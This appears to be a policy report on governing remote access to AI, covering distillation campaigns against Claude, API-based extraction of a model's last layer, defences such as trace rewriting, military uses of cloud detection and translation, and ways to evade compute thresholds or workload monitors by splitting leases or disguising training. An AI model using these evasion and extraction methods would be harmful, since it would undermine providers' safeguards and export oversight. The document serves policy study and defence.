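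Performance comparisons don't settle the question. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that from January to May 2026 the best models with downloadable weights were on average about four months behind the best closed ones. Either copying or competent research that builds on published ideas could produce a short, steady lag like this. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that many of the most notable innovations came from the companies with the most compute, and that companies with less are unlikely to innovate faster. If so, Chinese developers, which have less compute than their American rivals, are probably keeping up partly by replicating other companies' advances, though not necessarily by querying their models.

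The effect of distillation could be measured directly by training the same model twice, with and without the collected answers. No such comparison appears to be public for any of the accused companies' models. Anthropic says it found "significant uplift" in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but gives no numbers. On the available evidence, distillation probably saves these companies months of work on particular skills, and the advisory's description of it as the core of their development is too strong.

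### Recovering a layer of a model's weights

Researchers have also used queries to recover facts about the teacher without training a student to imitate it. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces this research to 2016, when Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied simple models, such as decision trees, through their prediction APIs. Later researchers extended the approach to image classifiers and language systems.

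*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, 2024) describes extracting the entire last layer of two commercial language models, OpenAI's Ada and Babbage, for under $20 in queries. This layer turns the model's internal result, a list of *h* numbers, into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Ada had about 50,000 possible tokens, but *h* was only 1,024, so every list of 50,000 scores was a combination of the same 1,024 patterns. With enough lists, the researchers could count the patterns to find *h* and reconstruct the layer up to a change of coordinates.

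The researchers estimated that extracting the same layer from GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a much more widely used model, would cost under $2,000. The method needed more detail about the scores than a plain text answer contains, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them.

The last layer holds a small share of a large model's weights, about 0.4 per cent in the biggest version of GPT-3, and nobody could run the model with that layer alone. But the experiment showed that an API can reveal actual weights, which is much closer than distillation to the transfer of technology that export law describes. Distillation gives the copier none of the teacher's weights, though it can produce a complete working model.

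### Defences and what they cost

Providers can look for large numbers of similar requests that focus on skills useful for training another model. Anthropic uses classifiers for this and bans the accounts involved. But a company testing its own product may also send thousands of similar requests, so stricter detection will catch more honest customers. Identity checks also burden honest customers. Anthropic now requires these checks when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or use from unsupported countries.

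Providers can also make the answers less useful for training. Claude summarises its reasoning before showing it, which gives a copier less detail but also makes it harder for an honest customer to see where the model went wrong. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes a method that rewrites good reasoning so that student models trained on it do worse. The method worked on two fairly capable student models. Telling the teacher model to write unhelpful reasoning in one step hardly worked, and students stayed within 3 per cent of their usual accuracy. The provider would therefore need to rewrite the reasoning for each answer in a separate step, which takes more computing power.

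NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. A copier might not notice until after training on them, which could waste its money. A customer wrongly suspected of copying would also get worse answers without being told, and could end up using faulty code or analysis that it had paid for.

A defence that stops a copier with 10,000 queries may fail against one with 10 million. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* therefore asks researchers to state the copier's budget when they test a defence. Copiers can also move to another provider. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills because the safeguards made the results poor. It then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, according to Anthropic, because it judged their safeguards weaker.

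The surest defence is to offer no API for the best models and build them only into the provider's own products. Lambert doubts that any leading company will do this, because too many customers depend on APIs. Uren thinks penalties against particular Chinese companies would be more promising than attempts to break up the resale market, but doubts that the US government will risk a trade dispute. In June, it held back from adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to its trade blacklist.

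Providers also have little control over a model's answers once users have saved them. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors and used them for distillation. Blocking every SenseTime account would not have prevented SenseTime from training a model on those records.

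## Target detection through commercial cloud services

An object detector's answers are useful immediately, whereas a developer copying a model has to train on the answers it collects. Cloud companies sell object detection to almost anyone, and most customers probably use it to count things like parked cars, cattle or damaged roofs, although the name of Kim's imagined endpoint, /target-detection, suggests a weapon.

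### From an image to a list of objects

A detection endpoint takes an image and returns a list of the objects that its model finds. Each entry has a label, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a box that marks the object's place in the image. Suppose a customer sends a tile, a square piece of a satellite image, measuring 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Each pixel covers half a metre of ground, so the tile shows an area 512 metres across. The answer might look like this, except that the customer's own program adds the last column:

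| Label | Confidence | Centre of box (pixels from left, from top) | Size in pixels | Position from the tile's north-west corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 0.94 | 412, 630 | 18 × 6 | 206 m east, 315 m south |
| Truck | 0.88 | 440, 632 | 17 × 6 | 220 m east, 316 m south |
| Storage tank | 0.71 | 820, 214 | 40 × 40 | 410 m east, 107 m south |
| Truck | 0.31 | 98, 906 | 12 × 5 | 49 m east, 453 m south |

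The customer sets the minimum confidence. A cut-off of 0.5 removes the last entry, which could be a shed or a real truck under a tree. The customer knows the map position of the tile's corner, which the provider doesn't need. If the customer deletes the location data before sending the file, the provider sees trucks beside a tank without being told where they are.

General detectors learn mostly from ground-level photographs, so they often do badly on overhead images, and they label objects only with broad categories such as "truck". A customer that wants to tell a fuel truck from a missile launcher needs a model trained on labelled overhead images of both. Some cloud companies provide general-purpose tools that let customers upload such images, train a detector on them and call it through an endpoint, so the military specialization comes from the customer's labels.

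### A daily watch on 10,000 square kilometres

One tile covers 0.512 × 0.512 ≈ 0.262 square kilometres. For an area of 10,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Lebanon, the customer needs:

10,000 ÷ 0.262 ≈ 38,000 calls per pass

38,000 × 365 ≈ 14 million calls a year, with one pass a day

In practice, customers overlap the tiles so that a vehicle cut off at the edge of one tile appears whole in the next. An overlap of 128 pixels raises the number of calls to about 50,000 per pass.

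An analyst who gets a single answer learns that two trucks stood beside a tank, which is hardly sensitive information. After a month of daily passes, the analyst knows how many trucks each depot normally has and on which days they leave, and can see at once when a depot has three times its usual number. Daily counts also make up for some of the detector's mistakes, because a detector that misses one truck in five every day will still show the number doubling. False alarms are more of a burden, because at a rate of one in every hundred tiles, someone has to check about 380 a day.

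Governments already buy this kind of product. The satellite imagery company Maxar announced a contract to supply automated detections to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency that analyses imagery (Maxar, 2025). Maxar identifies aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars in many places at once, and helps the agency count them and spot trends and anomalies.

At $1.50 per thousand images, about what large cloud companies charge, detection costs $57 per pass, or about $21,000 for a year of daily passes. Fresh satellite images cost far more. Even at $5 per square kilometre, the images for a single pass would cost $50,000.

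A provider would struggle to pick out a military customer from this traffic, because crop insurers and disaster agencies also scan large areas repeatedly. A customer who wanted to avoid detection could split the work across a thousand accounts, each sending only 38 tiles a day.

### The Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud

In the best-documented military case, the cloud services mostly processed speech and text instead of images. *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes how the Israeli military used Microsoft's Azure cloud during the war in Gaza to compile, transcribe and translate intercepted phone calls, texts and audio messages. An intelligence officer told the reporters that Azure could find passages in the text where people gave each other directions. Analysts could then cross-reference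 those passages with the military's own AI systems to pinpoint a location.

According to internal company figures the reporters saw, the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence in March 2024 was nearly 200 times as high as before the week leading up to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The data it stored on Microsoft's servers had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes (13.6 million gigabytes) by July 2024. The 200-fold rise is hard to interpret because the earlier level may have been very low, and the figures don't show which OpenAI models the military used.

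Errors in a general service can carry over into targeting. One officer had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The military says that Arabic speakers are supposed to check translations, and that analysts and senior officers examine each target independently. Mednick and colleagues give good evidence that commercial services contributed to target selection, but nobody outside the military can say how many strikes depended on those services.

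Israel's military bought access to OpenAI's models through Azure rather than directly from OpenAI. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the military, and its policies prohibited customers from using its products to develop weapons or harm people. A developer that sells through another company's cloud may know even less about the final customer than the cloud company does.

Microsoft (2025) answered in May that it had found "no evidence to date" of anyone using its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It based this on interviews with dozens of employees and a review of documents. These sources could have revealed what Microsoft's staff knew, but not necessarily how the customer was using the service.

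On 6 August, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. According to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026), the Guardian claimed that the unit collected and analysed millions of calls a day. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. The company and the lawyers examined Microsoft's own business records without opening the customer's files. The records supported parts of the article, including that Israel's defence ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services.

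On 25 September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services. Smith, the company's president, said the reason was mass surveillance of civilians, which Microsoft's terms forbid. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, he told employees that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers. Microsoft made no finding that the services had helped to select targets. The Institute for Human Rights and Business notes in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* that outside journalism prompted the action, not warnings from staff.

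Unit 8200 had weeks to prepare. According to Guardian reporting excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Amazon and the military did not comment. Such a move is technically easy for a large customer. A 100-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer all 13.6 petabytes in under two weeks. Google and Amazon were already supplying the Israeli military under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021.

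Microsoft finished its inquiry in June 2026. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company says the findings had not changed and that it still provides the ministry with cloud and AI services, including translation. It is strengthening its checks before it signs national security contracts. This is sensible for a provider that won't look at customers' files afterwards, although a customer can change how it uses storage or translation long after the contract begins.

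The company had looked more closely at the emergency support it gave Israel earlier, in the weeks after the October 2023 attack, to help rescue hostages. It approved some requests and refused others. Staff could do this because they received the requests one at a time, which can't happen with a service that translates automatically.

### Project Maven

Maven is a US military programme centred on detection. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to bring AI into military work, and NGA took over the imagery part in January 2023, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Like a commercial vision API, its models find and identify objects in images and video, but they focus on objects and places that matter to commanders. The project has also generated millions of labels, which are much harder for an outsider to obtain than a detection program.

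Most users see these detections through Palantir's Maven Smart System software. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) describes a five-year contract to extend it to thousands of users at five military commands. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

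The published results are mostly about speed. NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, told a conference that Maven had cut one targeting cell's work in an exercise from hours to minutes (Breaking Defense, 2025). He added that Army leaders wanted units to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds, so twenty officers sharing the work would each have 72 seconds per target. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says* reports that analysts got through 40 per cent more imagery in a year with help from computer vision.

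None of these figures measures accuracy. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Deaths also depend on where and how intensely a military is fighting, so a rise after the system's introduction doesn't prove that the AI caused it. But the Pentagon has access to the strike records and could publish a comparison if the records showed an improvement.

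Maven and the Israeli case involve some of the same functions, with different amounts of military purpose built into them:

| Function | Documented military use | What it contributes | What people or other systems still have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Israeli recordings of phone calls | Lets analysts search a person's past calls | Decide whose calls matter |
| Transcription and translation | Intercepted Arabic speech | Makes large amounts of speech searchable | Catch errors |
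| Text search | Finding people who give directions | Leads to a person or place | Confirm the meaning and location |
| Object detection | Maxar's counts for NGA | Shows where vehicles, ships and aircraft are | Identify whose they are and whether an attack would be lawful |
| Targeting system | Maven; Israel's in-house systems | Combines sources and speeds up the choice of targets | Approve the attack |

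General services such as storage and translation supply most of the material, and the targeting system helps officers choose from it. Without storage and translation, the Israeli systems would have had fewer conversations to draw on. Analysts could still have found targets without a targeting system by searching translated calls, but more slowly. A translation provider can't tell from a single request whether the sentence will help free a hostage or plan a strike, and often the customer doesn't know yet either.

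### Claude on the Pentagon's systems

Microsoft could at least disable the ministry's services. Anthropic can't disable the versions of Claude that run on Pentagon systems, although it switched off Fable worldwide in June 2026 within hours of the Commerce Department's letter.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Defense Department (the "Department of War" to the Trump administration) has used special models called Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025. Anthropic hands over a model, and outside cloud companies and the department test it before use. After that, Anthropic can't see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. A safeguard gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't access the scores.

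Anthropic could therefore limit the department's use only by contract. Its terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare. The department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused in February 2026, and in March the department designated it a supply chain risk and ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

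Little is public about what Claude did for the military or how often. The media reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic described this as a misunderstanding, and its chief executive told the department that the company had no objection to the use.

Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August, the California court found one designation unlawful and said it was undisputed that Anthropic could not access the deployed models. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on procurement security. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority answered the point about remote control by noting that Anthropic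 shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The judges wrote that the department can't use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber".

Both courts have a point about access. The department has a working copy that Anthropic can't take back, so it keeps its present capability. But it depends on Anthropic for the next model, and an old copy falls behind quickly when leading developers release new models every few months. It is less clear that openly stated contract terms make a supplier a security risk. The dissenting judge thought Congress had meant the law for sabotage and deception.

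Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

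### US arms rules and "defense services"

Anthropic's dispute concerned an American customer. When the customer is a foreign military, an American company also has to consider the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on arms exports. ITAR cover "defense articles", the military items on the US Munitions List, whereas the EAR cover dual-use items. The list includes fire-control systems, which aim weapons, and electronic systems specially designed for intelligence work. ITAR also control software directly related to a defense article.

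Unlike the EAR, the ITAR generally cover services. A company provides a "defense service" if it helps a foreign person design, build, repair, operate or use a defense article, or if it trains foreign forces. It needs the State Department's approval even when the help takes place in the United States and no equipment leaves the country. Whether a login is an export therefore matters less here, because the help itself can require approval.

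If an American company builds a model that recognises a particular army's missile launchers and sends their positions to a foreign army's artillery system, the model is probably a defense article or software directly related to one. If the company keeps the model on its own servers and lets the customer call it through an endpoint, it is arguably still helping a foreign army use a defense article.

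A general vision API usually falls outside ITAR for two reasons. First, the Munitions List often covers software only if it is "specially designed" for a military item, and the definition of that term excludes software developed for general purposes. Second, the provider gives a foreign army the same automatic answers it gives a farmer or an insurer, without helping on a particular weapon. The same reasoning applies to storage and translation.

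If a cloud company's engineers connected its translation service to a foreign army's targeting system and adjusted it to work better there, they could be providing a defense service, even though the translation service remained uncontrolled. Microsoft sells the Israeli ministry professional services, but no public evidence shows that its engineers did this kind of work.

In July 2024, the State Department proposed a broader definition of "defense service" that would cover some intelligence assistance to foreign governments even when no defense article is involved. Under that definition, a company that analysed intercepted calls for a foreign army could need approval. It would still be debatable whether a general API provides "assistance" when the foreign army does all the analysis.

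### What cutting off an API achieves

The usual objection to controlling detection APIs is that an army can run the models itself. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) gives two examples. Ukraine's military runs small models, with millions of weights, on Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which have about a fourteenth of the computing power of an H200. Zhousidun, a Chinese-made image dataset, is designed to train a detector for radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers.

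The arithmetic supports them. A detector with about 25 million weights needs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations for one tile, so a full pass over the 10,000 square kilometres takes:

38,000 × 2 × 10^11 ≈ 7.6 × 10^15 operations

One Jetson Orin running at a tenth of its maximum speed could finish this in about eighteen minutes. A year of daily passes would take less than a third of the computing that the turbine company needed to fine-tune Kimi-K3.1-Pro, so no threshold based on computing power will detect it.

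Military users also have good reasons to prefer a local model. A cloud provider can't read their images or cut them off, and the model still works when the enemy jams the network. A half-second wait for a remote answer matters little to someone counting trucks at a depot, but a drone flying at 20 metres a second travels ten metres in that time.

The objection is strongest for detecting common objects. Gupta and Reddie's examples show that capable users can build specialised detectors cheaply, but don't show how well these detectors work against camouflage or decoys. An army without good labelled images gains little from its own copy of a detection program, and might depend for longer on a company that has trained a better model. Cutting off a competent army from an ordinary vision API would probably set it back a few weeks. A small armed group with no engineers might be set back more, though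 AI coding tools can now help it set up a local detector.

Cutting off storage and translation is more disruptive, because few organisations can quickly replace petabytes of storage and the systems built around it. But Unit 8200 reportedly moved its recordings within days, and anyone can run OpenAI's transcription model, Whisper, on their own machines because its weights are public. Microsoft's decision was worthwhile in itself because it kept the company's services from supporting surveillance that its terms forbid. The decision would have limited the surveillance much more if the other large cloud companies had refused the same work.

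In the satellite example, the supplier of images has more power than the owner of the detector. A user can copy a detection model once and run it for years, but needs new images every day. The United States used this kind of power in March 2025, when it suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images through a US government programme for several days. Ukraine could still run its own detectors, but only on images it already had or could get elsewhere.

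## How the cases compare, and when repeated use builds up capability

The cases differ most in what a user still has when access stops. In March 2025 Ukraine still had its detectors but temporarily lost access to some of the images it used them on. If a Chinese developer loses a chip lease, the model it has already trained works as well as before, but the developer cannot train the next one.

### The cases against the five questions

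The table compares the cases by function, amount, choice of job, duration and what the user keeps. The dispute over whether a login is an export has no separate row because it affects all of them.

| Case | Function | Amount | Who chooses the job | Duration | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech's lease in Jakarta | Anything the chips can do | 2,304 Blackwell chips | Tenant | Lease term not public | Weights, code, experience |
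| Lease just under the November limit | Anything the chips can do | About 758 H100s | Tenant | No time limit | Weights, code, experience |
| Tinker | Adapting an existing model | $11 to $480 for the turbine job | Customer, from a list of models | As long as the customer pays | Weights of the add-on |
| OpenAI's fine-tuning service | Adapting an existing model | Small jobs | Customer, within OpenAI's methods | No new jobs from January 2027 | Examples and saved answers |
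| Fable 5 in June 2026 | Answers from a general model | Whatever the account allows | User, within the safeguards | Three days, then a shutdown | Saved answers |
| Querying linked to Alibaba, as reported in June 2026 | Answers chosen for training | 28.8 million exchanges | Whoever writes the prompts | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Data for a second model |
| Detection API | Labels and positions of objects | 14 million calls a year in the example | Customer picks images; provider sets labels | Daily | Lists of objects and patterns of movement |
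| Israeli ministry's use of Azure | Storage, transcription, translation | 13.6 petabytes stored | Ministry | Partly ended in September 2025 | Recordings and translated text |

If every provider in the table closed these accounts tonight, INF Tech and the Tinker customer could keep using the weights they had downloaded, but OpenAI's customer would lose its tuned model. Alibaba would still have the answers and could train on them over the next few weeks. The detection customer would lose the detector but would still know where the trucks were yesterday, which is enough for an attack in the morning but of little use a month later.

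The amount of computing is therefore a poor guide to how permanent the effects are. A year of detection takes less computing than one large fine-tuning job, yet nobody can withdraw the results, whereas OpenAI can withdraw nearly all of the training done through its service. An official who wants to be able to reverse a decision should probably ask what users can download before asking about the chips involved.

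### The concentration argument

Kim worries that an actor could build up military capability through repeated remote use although no single step looks like a transfer. The argument has four steps:

1. Each call or lease is small and permitted.
2. The results of many calls add up.
3. One organisation holds many accounts or contracts.
4. Nobody sees the total.

Most API calls are small and permitted, but that description does not fit the biggest deals. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would have 36,000 chips under one contract, and before the November rule ByteDance had no reason to hide the cluster's size by splitting it up. The querying campaigns fit the description only in part. The accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba in June averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which is small, but Anthropic does not permit Chinese companies to use Claude.

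Whether repeated calls build up capability depends on what the user does with the results. Training accumulates well if a developer saves a checkpoint and continues from it later. The engineer in Kim's example would gain little by calling /train a hundred times and starting from nothing each time. Collected answers accumulate as long as the prompts keep covering new problems. A user can gradually learn from daily detections how a depot works, though that knowledge goes out of date. Much ordinary use builds up hardly any capability. For example, a company that has a model translate a million letters gets the translations but doesn't become better able to translate.

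There is good evidence that single organisations hold many accounts, as about 25,000 were linked to Alibaba. The evidence is weaker for chips. ByteDance has discussed clusters in more than one country, and the company in the suitcase case rented through one firm and then another. No public case shows a developer dividing a lease to stay under the limit, but the limit is only a few weeks old, so the lack of cases isn't very reassuring.

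Anthropic found the campaigns by adding up use across accounts, so the claim that nobody sees the total is too strong. But it could not see what the same companies requested from other providers, just as a landlord in Malaysia cannot see a tenant's lease in Thailand. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) identifies this limited view as the main weakness of billing records, which cover only one provider's customers.

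The argument works best for large-scale querying, where thousands of small accounts produced something valuable. It explains less about rented clusters, where most of the known capability comes from a few large, openly negotiated contracts that are hard to overlook because of the sums involved.

### Three leases of 700 chips

A developer could still try to make a large cluster out of smaller leases. Suppose a company in Shanghai rents 700 H100s from each of three operators in different countries, with no connection between them. Each lease stays below the 12-million-unit limit in the November rule. Together they come to:

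3 × 700 × 15,830 ≈ 33 million units

This is 2.8 times the limit. Over 90 days, at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, the chips could perform:

2,100 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.40 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 6.5 × 10^24 operations

That is nearly twice the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, if the three sites could work as one.

For running a finished model, 2,100 chips spread across three countries are as useful as 2,100 in one building. The company loads a copy of the model at each site and sends each site a third of the questions. No question depends on the answer to another, so the sites never need to communicate. Satellite tiles can be split among the sites just as easily. Heim and Egan point out that a provider can spread copies of a model over many data centres, because only the small group of chips sharing a copy needs fast connections.

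Training is harder to divide because all the chips adjust the same weights. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which its developers adjusted about 235,000 times. On the three leases, each adjustment would take about 17 seconds, and the sites would then have to combine their results before starting the next one. At two bytes per weight, each site would have to send 1.34 terabytes every 17 seconds, or about 630 gigabits per second. A tenant is unlikely to get a connection that fast between sites owned by three unrelated landlords.

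### Training one model at several sites

Researchers have found ways to communicate less. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The sites then compare how far each copy has moved, combine the changes into one update, and continue from the shared result. If the company's three sites did this every 100 steps and sent one byte per weight, each would need:

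671 × 10^9 × 8 bits ÷ 1,700 seconds ≈ 3.2 gigabits per second

Connections of this kind are realistic. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

The resulting models are also close to normal quality. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes training models of 2, 5 and 9 billion weights on eight separate groups of chips that did not wait for one another. The 5-billion-weight model averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests, against 70.1 for ordinary training, and the method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. It also coped with groups running at different speeds on different generations of chip, as someone renting from three providers might need it to. However, the researchers worked at Google and had its hardware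 and engineers.

*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a project with much less control over its machines. Anyone could join, and participants trained a 72-billion-weight model on 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. This took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations by the usual rule of thumb, a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's total. The model did about as well as centrally trained models of similar size. One of those was Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, so Covenant-72B was not close to the best models of 2026.

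Dividing the training among sites makes it less efficient. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which going from one site to eight was equivalent to cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, and extends the trend to a factor of six for 10,000 sites. The same trend gives a factor of about 1.24 for three sites, so the company could repeat DeepSeek-V3's run in about 57 days, compared with 46 days if all the chips were together and 138 days on a single lease of 700 chips. The newer Google results suggest an even smaller loss. Nobody appears to have shown this publicly with a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, so the company would be taking a risk, though probably a worthwhile one.

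The method doesn't make the largest training runs possible. Matching Grok 4's estimated total in 90 days would take more than 230 leases of 700 H100s, even if dividing the work caused no loss of efficiency. A developer might be able to keep three leases quiet but is unlikely to manage it with 230. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about volunteer networks, whose largest runs at the end of 2025 used a thousandth of the compute of the largest centralised ones. The networks were growing quickly, but Epoch doubted that they would gather enough chips to catch up this decade. Large companies have less reason to divide their training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, but Epoch expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres before they try it.

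Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because much of the work is writing attempts at problems, and separate machines can write separate attempts. In the INTELLECT-2 project, more than 800 machines wrote attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model, using four times as much compute as the machines that updated its weights. As developers move more of their compute into reinforcement learning, a limit on each site will restrict them less.

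BIS could argue that the company's software turns the three sites into "linked data centers", whose power the November rule adds together. But the licence requirement depends on what an operator knows, and none of the three landlords would know about the others unless the tenant told them, though they might notice the traffic. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests monitoring how much data a cluster exchanges and with which addresses, but says this will be difficult unless providers share information. Each site in the example would send about 670 gigabytes every 28 minutes to the same few places. Ordinary training clusters send little data outside, so a landlord who checked the traffic would have good reason to ask the tenant about it.

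### Billing records and identity checks

Providers already hold the records needed to add up a customer's computing. They know which chips each customer rents and for how many hours, and a customer can't easily falsify this because it is also what the customer pays for. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose audits in which a provider estimates each customer's total twice a year:

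operations = maximum speed × share of it used × seconds × number of chips

An audit like this measures work done over time, whereas the November rule measures capacity at one moment, so each misses something the other can catch. The rule allows 700 H100s to run for years. A limit on total operations would prevent that, but a developer could leave before reaching it, move its checkpoint to another provider and continue training. DeepSeek-V3's checkpoint would be roughly 10 terabytes, which would take about five hours to transfer at 5 gigabits per second.

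Both gaps come from counting one provider at a time. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want cloud providers to share data, as banks do to detect fraud. Heim and Egan suggested in 2023 that providers set warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of a threshold, then check whether customers near it also rent elsewhere. A cryptographic method called private set intersection lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Each of the three leases is at 92 per cent of the November limit, so under this scheme all three operators would have checked.

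The check fails if the company rents through three firms with different names, so providers also need to know who owns their customers. Heim and colleagues found that providers routinely collect names, addresses, payment details and network addresses, but that customers can fake much of this. Asking for the real owners helps, and commercial databases can trace many of them, though Avellar and Grunewald caution that such databases miss some owners and go out of date. A landlord with one tenant in 32 racks can investigate that tenant properly, but an API provider has far more customers, and many of the requests come from programs. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that identity schemes designed for a few large training customers do not carry over easily to such traffic.

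In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report when one trained a very large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks were also based on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so the department could still have adopted them, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule.

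The proposal would not have covered INF Tech's computing provider, which is Indonesian, but would have covered a Shanghai company that rents a cluster in Ohio. The November rule apparently leaves that company out, so with the proposal stalled, neither rule requires anyone to check it.

### Telling training from inference

A provider may know how many chips a customer uses but not what the customer uses them for. Modern chips have built-in counters that track power, temperature, memory use and other signals. Three studies from 2026 show how much a provider can infer from such signals without seeing code or data.

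Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine counters once a second during 1,404 test runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. They trained a classifier to recognise training and tested it on jobs they had disguised. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured a chip's power draw with an external probe. The probe is harder to defeat, because someone who controls the software can feed a monitor false counter readings. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but trained the monitor only on permitted work, so that it raised an alarm at anything else.

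| Study | Signal | Tested on | Ordinary training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in counters | Nine chip models, up to eight chips together | 98.2 per cent accuracy | 43 to 87 per cent on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo | Power draw | One H200 | 97 per cent accuracy | 48 to 88 per cent on the hardest kind; at least 98 per cent with an added test |
| Kimpson | Power supply current, compared with permitted work | One H200 | At least 99.9 per cent of five-second samples | All 188 episodes hidden among ordinary queries |

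In the first two studies, small fine-tuning jobs mixed with other work were among the hardest to detect. A customer that hides training this way gets less of it done per hour, so the method suits a small job much better than a frontier training run. Thresholds based on computing power also miss these small jobs.

A highly accurate classifier can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 customers say they only run finished models, and ten of them are secretly training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. One check at those rates would flag all ten, along with about 30 honest customers. Repeated checks would clear some of the 30, unless their work consistently looks like training.

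Kimpson's method had a much lower false-alarm rate, with one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but its alarm level must be set from an honest recording of that work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute recording, the monitor missed one of the hidden training runs completely. The experiment used a single chip and a model with only 168 million weights, and nobody adjusted the disguise in response to the monitor.

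None of the three studies tried to distinguish one kind of training from another, so they would not help a compute provider detect a customer who claims to be training a recommender system, which the November rule exempts, but is really training a language model.

How much privacy customers lose depends on how closely a provider looks. Chip-hours reveal almost nothing beyond what is on the bill. Heim and colleagues warn that some detailed measurements from inside a machine could expose facts about a customer's data. Monitoring queries is more intrusive because the provider has to read what people ask, and Ansari notes that this affects users directly, unlike monitoring a training run. Providers could reasonably record chip-hours for every customer, use power and traffic patterns for large leases, and read content only when they have a specific reason for suspicion.

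### Revocation, logs and wider access

People who doubt the concentration argument can reply that a provider may close an account at any time. This is a good reply for anything the user can't download, but for training it depends on when the account is closed. If the three providers cancel on day 20, the company has a checkpoint of a half-trained model that it can finish training elsewhere, and by day 60 it already has the finished weights.

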